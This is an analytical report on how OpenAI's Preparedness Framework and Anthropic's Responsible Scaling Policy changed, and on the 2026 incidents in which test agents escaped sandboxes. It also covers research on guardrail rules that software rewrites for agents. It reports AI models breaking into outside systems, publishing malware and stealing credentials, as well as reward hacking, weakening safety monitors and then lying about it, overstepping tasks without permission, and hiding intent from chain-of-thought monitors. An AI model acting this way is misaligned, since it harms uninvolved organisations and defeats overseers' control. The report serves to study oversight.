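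The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented kind of danger. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model and while it develops a Critical one. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can overrule the leadership.

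OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, promised "stronger requirements" for what counts as minimising a risk. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, one critic found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models (those that act against their developer's intentions) inside the company. But the text did not specify how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, so the critic thought it "isn't much of a commitment".

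The new version ends with an incomplete change log of twelve items. In 2023 OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations. Under the 2025 text, outsiders evaluate a model's capabilities if OpenAI thinks the deployment warrants it and if such testing is available and feasible. The log does not include this change.

### Two clauses that loosened the rules

Two other changes matter more for what OpenAI may do with a new model.

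| Situation | December 2023 | April 2025 | Change log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards | No special provision | OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires, on three conditions | Mentions an "approach for maintaining responsible safeguards" |
| OpenAI derives a model from one below the High threshold | No exemption; OpenAI tests continually, including fine-tuned versions | Ordinarily no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly | No mention |

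Section 4.3, the clause on rivals, lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and share information to prove that it is.

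A reasonable argument for such a clause is that if anyone can already get a dangerous capability elsewhere, one company's restrictions burden its users and prevent little harm. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the first condition, and once a rival has raised the general level of risk, almost any further release looks like a small addition. If several developers reason this way about one another, the third condition only requires each of them to be somewhat better than a careless competitor.

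The change log discloses the clause, but a reader who saw the word "maintaining" would hardly expect it to permit reducing safeguards. Section 4.2 also mentions rivals. It lists what the Safety Advisory Group considers when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, including the risk that other companies' models already pose. None of the three conditions applies to this factor, so a rival's behaviour could influence an ordinary decision without any public acknowledgement.

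The exemption for derived models is in a footnote. It covers models that OpenAI makes from another model by distilling (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one), fine-tuning (training a model further on selected data) or quantising (storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it is cheaper to run). Distilled and quantised copies are usually weaker than the original, and OpenAI was releasing models more often, so there was a case for not repeating every precaution.

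Fine-tuning is different because it can make a model better at a dangerous task. The 2023 version gave this as a reason to test fine-tuned models. The exemption is also partly circular, since testing is the obvious way to find out whether a model has become more capable. The main text still covers distilled models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable.

Both changes narrow the requirements by permitting conduct that the 2023 text did not. OpenAI made them fifteen months before the breach, so they were not a response to it.

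### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and its first to be treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' policies, alleged that the release violated OpenAI's framework because the company had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that the framework requires at this level. Such a violation would also have been illegal under California's Senate Bill 53.

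OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it would clarify it.

The disputed words, "in conjunction with", appear in a table that has one column for risks and another for required safeguards. According to the risk column, a High cyber model that could get around monitoring or sandboxes (isolated environments for running software) might, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment and contains no condition about autonomy.

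The Midas Project's reading is closer to the text, because an appendix lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that it has dealt with misalignment. On that basis, the requirement still applies to a model that lacks autonomy, and OpenAI can demonstrate that lack to satisfy it. OpenAI's reading is not absurd, since each safeguard is there to address the risk beside it.

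OpenAI does not appear to have made the promised clarification. In May 2026 it published the Frontier Governance Framework, a companion document on its legal duties, which describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of changes that developers leave out of their own accounts, counts only the 2023 and 2025 versions of the Preparedness Framework. The ambiguous sentence was therefore still there in July, when OpenAI's models did get out of a sandbox.

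### The breach

The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual guardrails, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack when they escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’* adds that the agents set up an improvised message board to coordinate. OpenAI discovered the activity on 19 July and notified Hugging Face.

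Removing the guardrails was normal practice. The framework calls for testing versions that almost never refuse, because a test can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to. Without the guardrails, safety depended mostly on the isolated environment, which OpenAI had assumed was secure. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concluded that the company should not rely on "sandboxing alone" to contain highly capable models.

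A second wrong assumption explains why no monitor was running. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Fukushima's level of protection was also based on an estimate that was too low. The volume of testing probably made matters worse. OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, which generated more data than employees could easily follow, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*.

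OpenAI had a monitoring system for some internal work. In July it described an internal model that had earlier taken misaligned actions. When OpenAI replayed some of those situations with a new monitor, the monitor caught considerably more of the actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. OpenAI had not applied this kind of monitoring to the test that went wrong.

The framework did not clearly require OpenAI to monitor what a model was trying to do during development. For a High model, it requires full safeguards before deployment but only "security controls" during development. Those controls include round-the-clock staff who respond to security logs, but such staff don't necessarily monitor the model's aims. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the breach was like a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not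 even passengers. A rule that concentrates on deployment does little to protect outsiders from a model that is still being tested.

The models' behaviour was also at fault. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating, and hard tasks that left the agents without a "safe exit". Better containment and monitoring limit the damage from such behaviour but don't remove the models' tendency towards it.

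### A Critical model under the old rules

On 7 August, less than three weeks after discovering the breach, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra played no part in the breach, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A Critical model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

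For such a model, the April 2025 text requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. This complied with the rule only if a list of controls in a blog post counts as specifying a standard. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. A company that wanted to ignore its framework would not have accepted this much disruption to its work.

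OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which still linked to its announcement of the April 2025 framework. OpenAI had written in that framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it did not do so.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced five main measures between August and November 2026. It explained the first two largely as responses to the breach. The faults given for the other three are inferred from how those measures work.

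| Measure | Announced | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring, at about 20 percent extra compute | August | Nobody was monitoring the models during the test |
| Training without live internet access | October | A single gap in isolation could give a model access to outside systems |
| Safety cases for research that uses AI agents | By November | Staff could start a risky test without first showing that its safeguards were adequate |
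| A safety review before each new stage | November | The framework's main requirements for High models applied only at deployment |
| Control Room, a central system for halting work | November | OpenAI had no uniform way to stop jobs spread across its research systems |

The monitors include classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the word or part of a word it produces at each step. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot confirm in that time that a serious warning is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The 20 percent is a share of the computing power used to run the monitored models, and it varies with the type of work, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens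 AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*.

At first, this fix kept part of the original flaw. In August, OpenAI made the monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, so it still relied on an estimate of capability to decide which models to monitor. By November, the company was monitoring its frontier models in all internal deployments that involved tools, which makes the same mistake less likely.

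Part of the monitoring system relies on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's own research in 2025 showed that a model that knows it is being watched can learn to hide its intentions in that reasoning, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI officials conceded to reporters that questions about the method remained. Classifiers that examine the model's internal activity may help, since they do not depend on what it writes.

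OpenAI built what it calls an "offline world" of stored web pages so that its agents can train without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI did not say what those safeguards would be. Without criteria, outsiders will not be able to tell whether OpenAI lifts the restriction because it is safe to do so or because the restriction has become inconvenient.

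The safety cases may be the most important change because they reverse the burden of proof. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved case. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI's proposal would be enough but thought that full implementation would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice. The value of the safety cases depends on who approves them. In its November post, OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions on whether the combined protections are sufficient, and that a board committee oversees them.

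The stage reviews take place before a model moves from research to use by employees, which gives employees' use its own check, and again before release to the public. The July agents were still at the research stage, so a review at the end of it would have come too late. The monitors and safety cases have to cover that stage.

Control Room gives each research job an identification number. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), before a model produces output, the software that runs it checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a person or a monitor has ordered a halt, Control Room refuses, and output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it refuses every request. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system. The 35 seconds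 begin only after a person or a monitor decides to intervene. The target for raising an alert is 30 minutes, so detection could take about fifty times as long as the halt.

### The second loss of containment

In August, OpenAI announced tighter isolation of its research systems. But on 20 September, a configuration error gave a model in training limited access to the internet, and the model contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October.

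The first repair was therefore incomplete. The isolation failed again, but the new monitoring layer behind it worked. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI said that a monitor had detected the incident. In July there had been no monitor to do so. One success does not establish how often the monitors catch an escape, because undetected escapes are not counted.

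OpenAI then cut off live internet access and had its strongest models attack the new arrangements, using hundreds of billions of tokens. Some agents got out of their sandboxes, and others found a way to communicate between machines that were supposed to be separate, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and contributed patches to the open-source software involved. It said its monitors currently caught every attempt to get around the restrictions but that future models might find unknown weaknesses. It also acknowledged that complete isolation was not yet feasible, because some monitoring and testing need outside connections.

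These tests are better evidence of repair than the August announcement, because OpenAI tried to break its own system and reported partly succeeding. But the company designed the tests, ran them and chose what to publish. In November it agreed to let four outside organisations assess parts of its work. One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

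### What remains unexplained

The models' tendency to break rules has proved harder to fix than their containment. In the autumn, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and sometimes went beyond its task without asking the user's permission. The decision suggests that OpenAI's pre-release checks can stop a product. It also means that training had made this behaviour worse in a model produced after the July breach.

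By then, OpenAI had begun to publish reports of misaligned behaviour. In October 2026 it disclosed two recent cases, covered by ABC News, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in completing their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

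These cases matter because most of the new measures depend on monitoring. An agent that disabled Control Room would cut itself off, since the system blocks all requests when it fails. But an agent that weakened a monitor might prevent an alarm, and Control Room would then never receive the order to halt. OpenAI can contain the fault, but it cannot show that the fault is gone until it understands why the agents did this.

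### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

When OpenAI announced the August measures, it said they were part of a wider tightening of standards as its models grew more capable, and not solely a response to the breach, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The same day, OpenAI's head of research, Mia Glaese, told reporters that "everything that we're doing" was meant to prevent another such incident.

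The two statements are compatible. Astra's rating would have required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards even without the breach. But the monitoring of tests addresses what went wrong in July so directly that the breach was probably the main reason for it.

California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who had led 31 lawmakers in requesting internal logs of the July incident, called OpenAI's refusal to hand them over "deeply concerning". Without the logs, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI and the investigators it admits. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the November agreements with outside assessors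 but argued that they fell short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give such assessors the same access as employees.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. The 2023 framework gave this team a central role, including monthly reports to the company's leadership and board. The current framework, from 2025, does not mention the team, so disbanding it would not have violated the framework.

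### The unpublished rewrite

OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. It does not appear to have published the new text by early December. OpenAI's *Safety* page, which lists its safety publications, shows none between 7 October and 9 November. The page does include a new edition of the Model Spec, but that document describes how models should behave rather than what OpenAI must do about dangerous ones.

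OpenAI's old and new rules cannot yet be compared clause by clause, and the claim that they are now stricter is based on its announcements. The April 2025 framework does not require the new monitoring, offline training, Control Room or safety cases for research. OpenAI could abandon any of them without revising the framework, just as US nuclear plants may be free to undo their voluntary flood protection.

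The reason for the rewrite calls for some caution, because a developer has the strongest motive to loosen a limit when its own product has just reached it. A threshold may really be out of date, though, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it would need to revise the document before a model became Critical. The rule most at risk of being loosened is the one that halts development of a Critical model, because OpenAI has already released Astra, which crossed that threshold. The new version should also settle whether a High cyber model needs protection against misalignment when OpenAI believes the model lacks autonomy, and whether the clause on rivals and the exemption for derived models will remain.

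## Anthropic: removing the commitment to pause

OpenAI has yet to publish its rewritten framework, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its rewrite on 24 February 2026. The new text dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause training if a model became dangerous before the right safeguards were in place. Anthropic attributed the change to competition between developers, not to an incident. In July, after the rewrite, the company found that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

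### The original commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the first frontier safety framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, linked safeguards to capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which included a deployment standard against misuse by users and a security standard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

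If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it could not, it had to withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to monitor any model still in training. If one became at least as capable as the model that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would "pause training" until it had met the security standard.

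A footnote weakened all of this by letting Anthropic lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces the footnote's history. The 2023 version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic broadened it in October 2024, six months before OpenAI adopted its own clause on rivals. The commitment to pause had therefore been conditional for sixteen months when Anthropic removed it.

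### The security standard in May 2025

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before first having to apply it. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the possible thieves it had to guard against. Version 2.2, effective on 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The standard still listed employees as possible thieves, but only covered those who neither had such access nor could request it.

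Days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model to trigger ASL-3, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic argued in its changelog that the danger from weapons came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's safeguards) was more likely to allow this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them made little difference to the risk.

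This reasoning addresses the purpose of the standard, but an employee who stole and published the weights could give everyone an unguarded model. The timing also invites suspicion, although it does not show that Anthropic would have failed the older standard. Anthropic disclosed the change on its website, calling it "a minor revision".

Obsolete also reported that Anthropic had dropped a 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic removed it in version 2.1 of the policy, in March 2025, on the grounds that capability thresholds do not come in neat levels. The policy's changelog listed the removal, but the summary on Anthropic's website omitted it.

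### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) distinguishes between what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it recommends for the whole industry. Several former commitments became recommendations or disappeared.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model outpaces its safeguards | Anthropic pauses training until it meets the security standard | Anthropic delays only in two scenarios that depend on its rivals |
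| Protecting weights from hostile states | Required once a model can dramatically accelerate AI progress | Recommended to the industry |
| A model that can replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher | Anthropic must show how it has made the risks of misalignment acceptable | No threshold at this level |
| Hacking ability | Anthropic assesses it and tests for it | No mention |
| Security audits | Anthropic plans audits, with independent checks and expert attacks on its defences | No audit clause |
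| Published assessment of overall risk | Not required | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Goals for future safety work | No public roadmap required | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |

Both scenarios for a delay concern "highly capable" models, which could fit into one year what would take two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate. If Anthropic had clear evidence that no rival would soon have such a model, it would delay its own until it could make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. If it had strong evidence that every rival with such a model could make that argument, it would delay until its own protections were at least as good as theirs.

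Neither scenario covers the situation Anthropic was worried about, a close race in which at least one company is careless. In such a race, Anthropic could go ahead with a model that it considered dangerous in absolute terms. If its case for doing so relied heavily on the risk that rivals were already creating, it would have to compare itself with them in a Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, would have to approve that report.

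Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and adds more if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows enough about the rivals, Anthropic is therefore free to continue, whereas the old policy kept the pause in force.

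Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy omits the audit clause, which has at best moved to another document. Version 2.2 required plans for independent checks of Anthropic's security risk assessments, sample audits of its controls and periodic tests by well-known outside attackers. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to publish updates in its Risk Reports. It is unclear whether any companion document contains the full audit commitment. Even if a Risk Report described the same audits, Anthropic could drop them more easily, because it can depart from the practices in a Risk Report if it tracks and reports the change, while a change to the policy needs the board's approval.

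Anthropic made two clarifications in version 3.1, in April 2026, and called both minor. One was that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which gives outsiders nothing to hold it to. The other was that the threshold for AI research meant doubling the overall pace of AI progress, not doubling researchers' productivity. A model would probably double productivity first, so Anthropic had chosen the reading that makes the threshold harder to reach.

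### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused development to build safeguards and the others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and its influence over the industry. The world could be less safe than if that company had continued.

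Anthropic was in effect arguing that the old rule was itself a hazard, like the NRC's 30-minute deadline for hydrogen monitors. That can be a good reason to remove a rule, but the case against the NRC's deadline was based on simulator training, whereas Anthropic relied on predictions about its rivals. Its argument works only if those rivals would not slow down in response to a pause, and if the safety research lost by pausing would matter more than the added danger from one more competitor at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described "has not yet arisen".

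Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to apply. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold of matching an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to publish its case that the risks of misalignment were acceptable, but not to pause, because ASL-3 security was already in place. Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same issues.

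Williams and Freund describe a related problem. The more a company stands to lose if its model crosses a threshold, the stronger its motive to decide that the model has not crossed it, and the public then gets a misleading picture of the risk. This is a good reason to redesign the thresholds or let someone else judge whether a model has crossed them, but a weaker reason to remove the consequences of crossing them.

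### What was gained and lost

Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to announce that it would not keep its promises. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that people had relied on those promises and that breaking them makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. He calls the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time. The new text also separates plans from recommendations, and Mowshowitz points out that if the recommendations describe what it takes to keep the world safe, a company that does less is, by its own account, not doing enough.

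Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more favourable. They consider the commitment to pause the main loss, because a company that stopped work would send a much stronger warning than one that published a worrying report and carried on. They also regret the weaker commitments on future security and fear that other developers will weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reporting. They agree that Anthropic failed to correct people who believed the pause was binding.

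They weigh this against the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to proceed. They also welcome the roadmap and a new promise to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is better and costs no more. Anthropic did not lower the protections already in place. However, it still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

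Their conclusion depends on a choice between three options: pausing and falling behind, keeping the promise but using the exception, and dropping the promise openly, which they prefer. But Anthropic could also have kept the pause and let the Trust or an outside body decide when a rival's behaviour justified an exception. That would have dealt with the competitive problem without leaving the decision to the people under the most commercial pressure.

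### The 2026 breaches

Version 3.0 no longer listed hacking among the capabilities it covered, but Anthropic kept testing for it. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six runs led to break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April.

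The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. In four runs it obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised each time that the system was real and carried on.
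- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used. The model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after it worked out that the target was real.

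Nobody had monitored the runs closely enough to notice the break-ins, and the first two organisations Anthropic reached had not detected them either. At first Anthropic considered the breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It pointed out that Claude had used an opening that already existed, whereas OpenAI's models had broken out.

A month later, Anthropic's account was less favourable to its models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it still blamed its operational security but added two failures of alignment. The models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. By then the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in another test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a misconfigured network could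 not explain that case.

### What Anthropic repaired

Anthropic stopped its hacking tests while it fixed how it ran them. It built a classifier that detects escape attempts or unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. Outside testers of unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards must now commit to checking that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, and to monitoring runs live. They must also give the model instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of telling it that it has no access, which may be false.

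These measures address the direct causes of the July breaches, and because there are several layers, one mistake should no longer be enough to cause a breach. At the end of August, Anthropic was still fixing other misconfigurations found in a review of recent internal tests. Models had made use of them, but none had led to a break-in outside the test environment. Anthropic had also asked METR to review the incidents independently.

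The models' behaviour is harder to repair. Anthropic suspects that it stems partly from flawed training tasks, which a model can complete only or most easily by cheating. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not that it caused the July breaches.

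Anthropic had been working on this problem before the breaches. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10 percent of them. Some flawed tasks still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases of models overstepping their limits, some involving US government websites. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token.

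### The documents after the breaches

There is no clear evidence that the breaches changed the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, about two weeks before the company discovered the breaches, and it is unclear whether a later version responds to them. When Anthropic described its repairs in August, it mentioned no change to the policy. Version 3.0 contained no specific rule about isolating or monitoring tests, so if Anthropic has not added one since, it could abandon the new precautions without narrowing the policy.

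The Risk Reports are a more likely place for such commitments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has sections on isolation and monitoring during training and evaluations. It also lists changes to the policy since the previous report. These cover capability thresholds, redactions and the governance of the reports, but not the containment of tests. Some of the governance changes strengthened the policy before the breaches came to light. In April, for example, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

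In October, Anthropic removed a goal from the roadmap because it had met that goal ahead of the January 2027 deadline. The goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as its public bounty programme. The original wording remains in a public archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, so anyone can check that the goal was completed rather than abandoned.

Anthropic did pause in November 2026, when it suspended the general release of new frontier models and postponed the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged "costly delays" but said the six-week postponement was a precaution and not a response to a specific risk. The company used the time to move technical staff to safety work and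 set up computing systems that better protect model weights.

The decision shows that Anthropic was willing to accept some competitive disadvantage on its own. It is little evidence of whether the company could survive a long pause, which was the concern behind version 3.0. Anthropic also itself chose how long the delay would last, whereas under version 2.2 training could resume only once the company had met the security standard.

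## Safety rules for AI agents that software rewrites after a failure

People rewrite the safety frameworks at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a new version can take months. In several research systems published in 2026, software revises an AI agent's safety rules after the agent makes a mistake. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code or sending email, and reading the result of each. A guardrail rule describes a kind of action that the surrounding software must block, such as deleting files outside a project folder.

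The text of a guardrail rule is itself the protection, so a looser rule changes what the agent can do in its next task. The footnotes proposed at San Onofre, by contrast, would not have altered the steam generators.

### Adding a rule after an incident

The simplest approach is to write a new rule each time something goes wrong. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) starts with human-written descriptions of incidents, such as a sensitive file having been copied into an unprotected folder. After each action, the agent checks whether any description for the tool it just used fits the current situation.

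Suppose an agent preparing a report on a computer's configuration copies the list of user accounts into a temporary folder. AIR makes the agent delete the copy, look for other exposed files and abandon the task. The agent then receives its plan, the command it ran, the resulting state and the description that matched, and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. Here, the rule blocks plans to copy files from system folders into user folders. Writing a rule took 36 to 94 seconds on average, depending on the type of agent.

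Xiao and colleagues tested agents running on GPT-5 that wrote code, controlled a simulated household robot or used a web browser. For more than 95 percent of the incidents that AIR detected, the new rule prevented a recurrence. They also ran a sample of tasks three times, keeping the rules between rounds. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 for the code agent, from 67 to 5 to 2 for the robot and from 8 to 1 to 0 for the browser agent. They knew of no comparable system, so they compared AIR only with versions of itself that had parts removed. Without the prepared recovery instructions, for example, the robot's success at cleaning up after an incident fell from 92 to 81 percent.

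A rule that blocked everything would also reduce incidents to zero. AIR reported no false incidents in 85 harmless tasks, but that test did not measure how often the new rules blocked harmless plans, so the amount of work lost to them is unknown.

Little in AIR's design favors looser rules, because it is not rewarded for finishing tasks and has no step for deleting a rule. But it can "refine" a rule when an incident gets past it, and it does not first check that the new wording still covers the incident that prompted the rule. Repeating the same tasks partly tested this. The code and browser agents had no incidents in the last round, so their rules had lost no protection on those tasks. The robot still had two incidents, and Xiao and colleagues do not say whether earlier rules had blocked them.

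*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes a stricter design in which the reviser can only add rules and the software keeps all the existing ones. This prevents the reviser from loosening the rules, but it also keeps mistaken rules in force.

### Adding exceptions to expert rules

People switch off safeguards that constantly interrupt them, so *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts both letting a harmful action through and blocking a harmless one as failures. The system starts with rules written by experts and records of past sessions that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It finds the sessions that the rules got wrong and looks for properties that separate the harmful ones from the harmless ones, such as whether a command deletes files or touches only temporary ones. It then tries edits that add a condition, an exception or a new rule, or remove a condition.

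AutoSpec keeps the edit with the best F1 score and repeats the process until no edit improves the score or AutoSpec reaches a set limit. If the rules block *H* harmful sessions, miss *M* harmful sessions and block *B* harmless ones, then F1 = 2*H* / (2*H* + *M* + *B*), which is 1 for a perfect set of rules.

The data consisted of 191 coding sessions and 100 sessions with a simulated robot. AutoSpec raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.98 for code and from 0.49 to 0.93 for the robot. A language model that classified sessions using examples from the same data scored 0.81 for code and 0.88 for the robot. Random edits did not improve on the expert rules.

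The published error counts cast some doubt on these comparisons. They imply that the code test contained 38 harmful sessions for the expert rules but 48 for AutoSpec. They also imply that the robot test used all 52 harmful sessions in the data, although Ma and colleagues say they tested on held-back sessions. A separate experiment, which trained on 70 percent of the tasks and tested on the rest, is better evidence. The revised rules in that experiment missed about one harmful session in twelve for code and one in nine for the robot.

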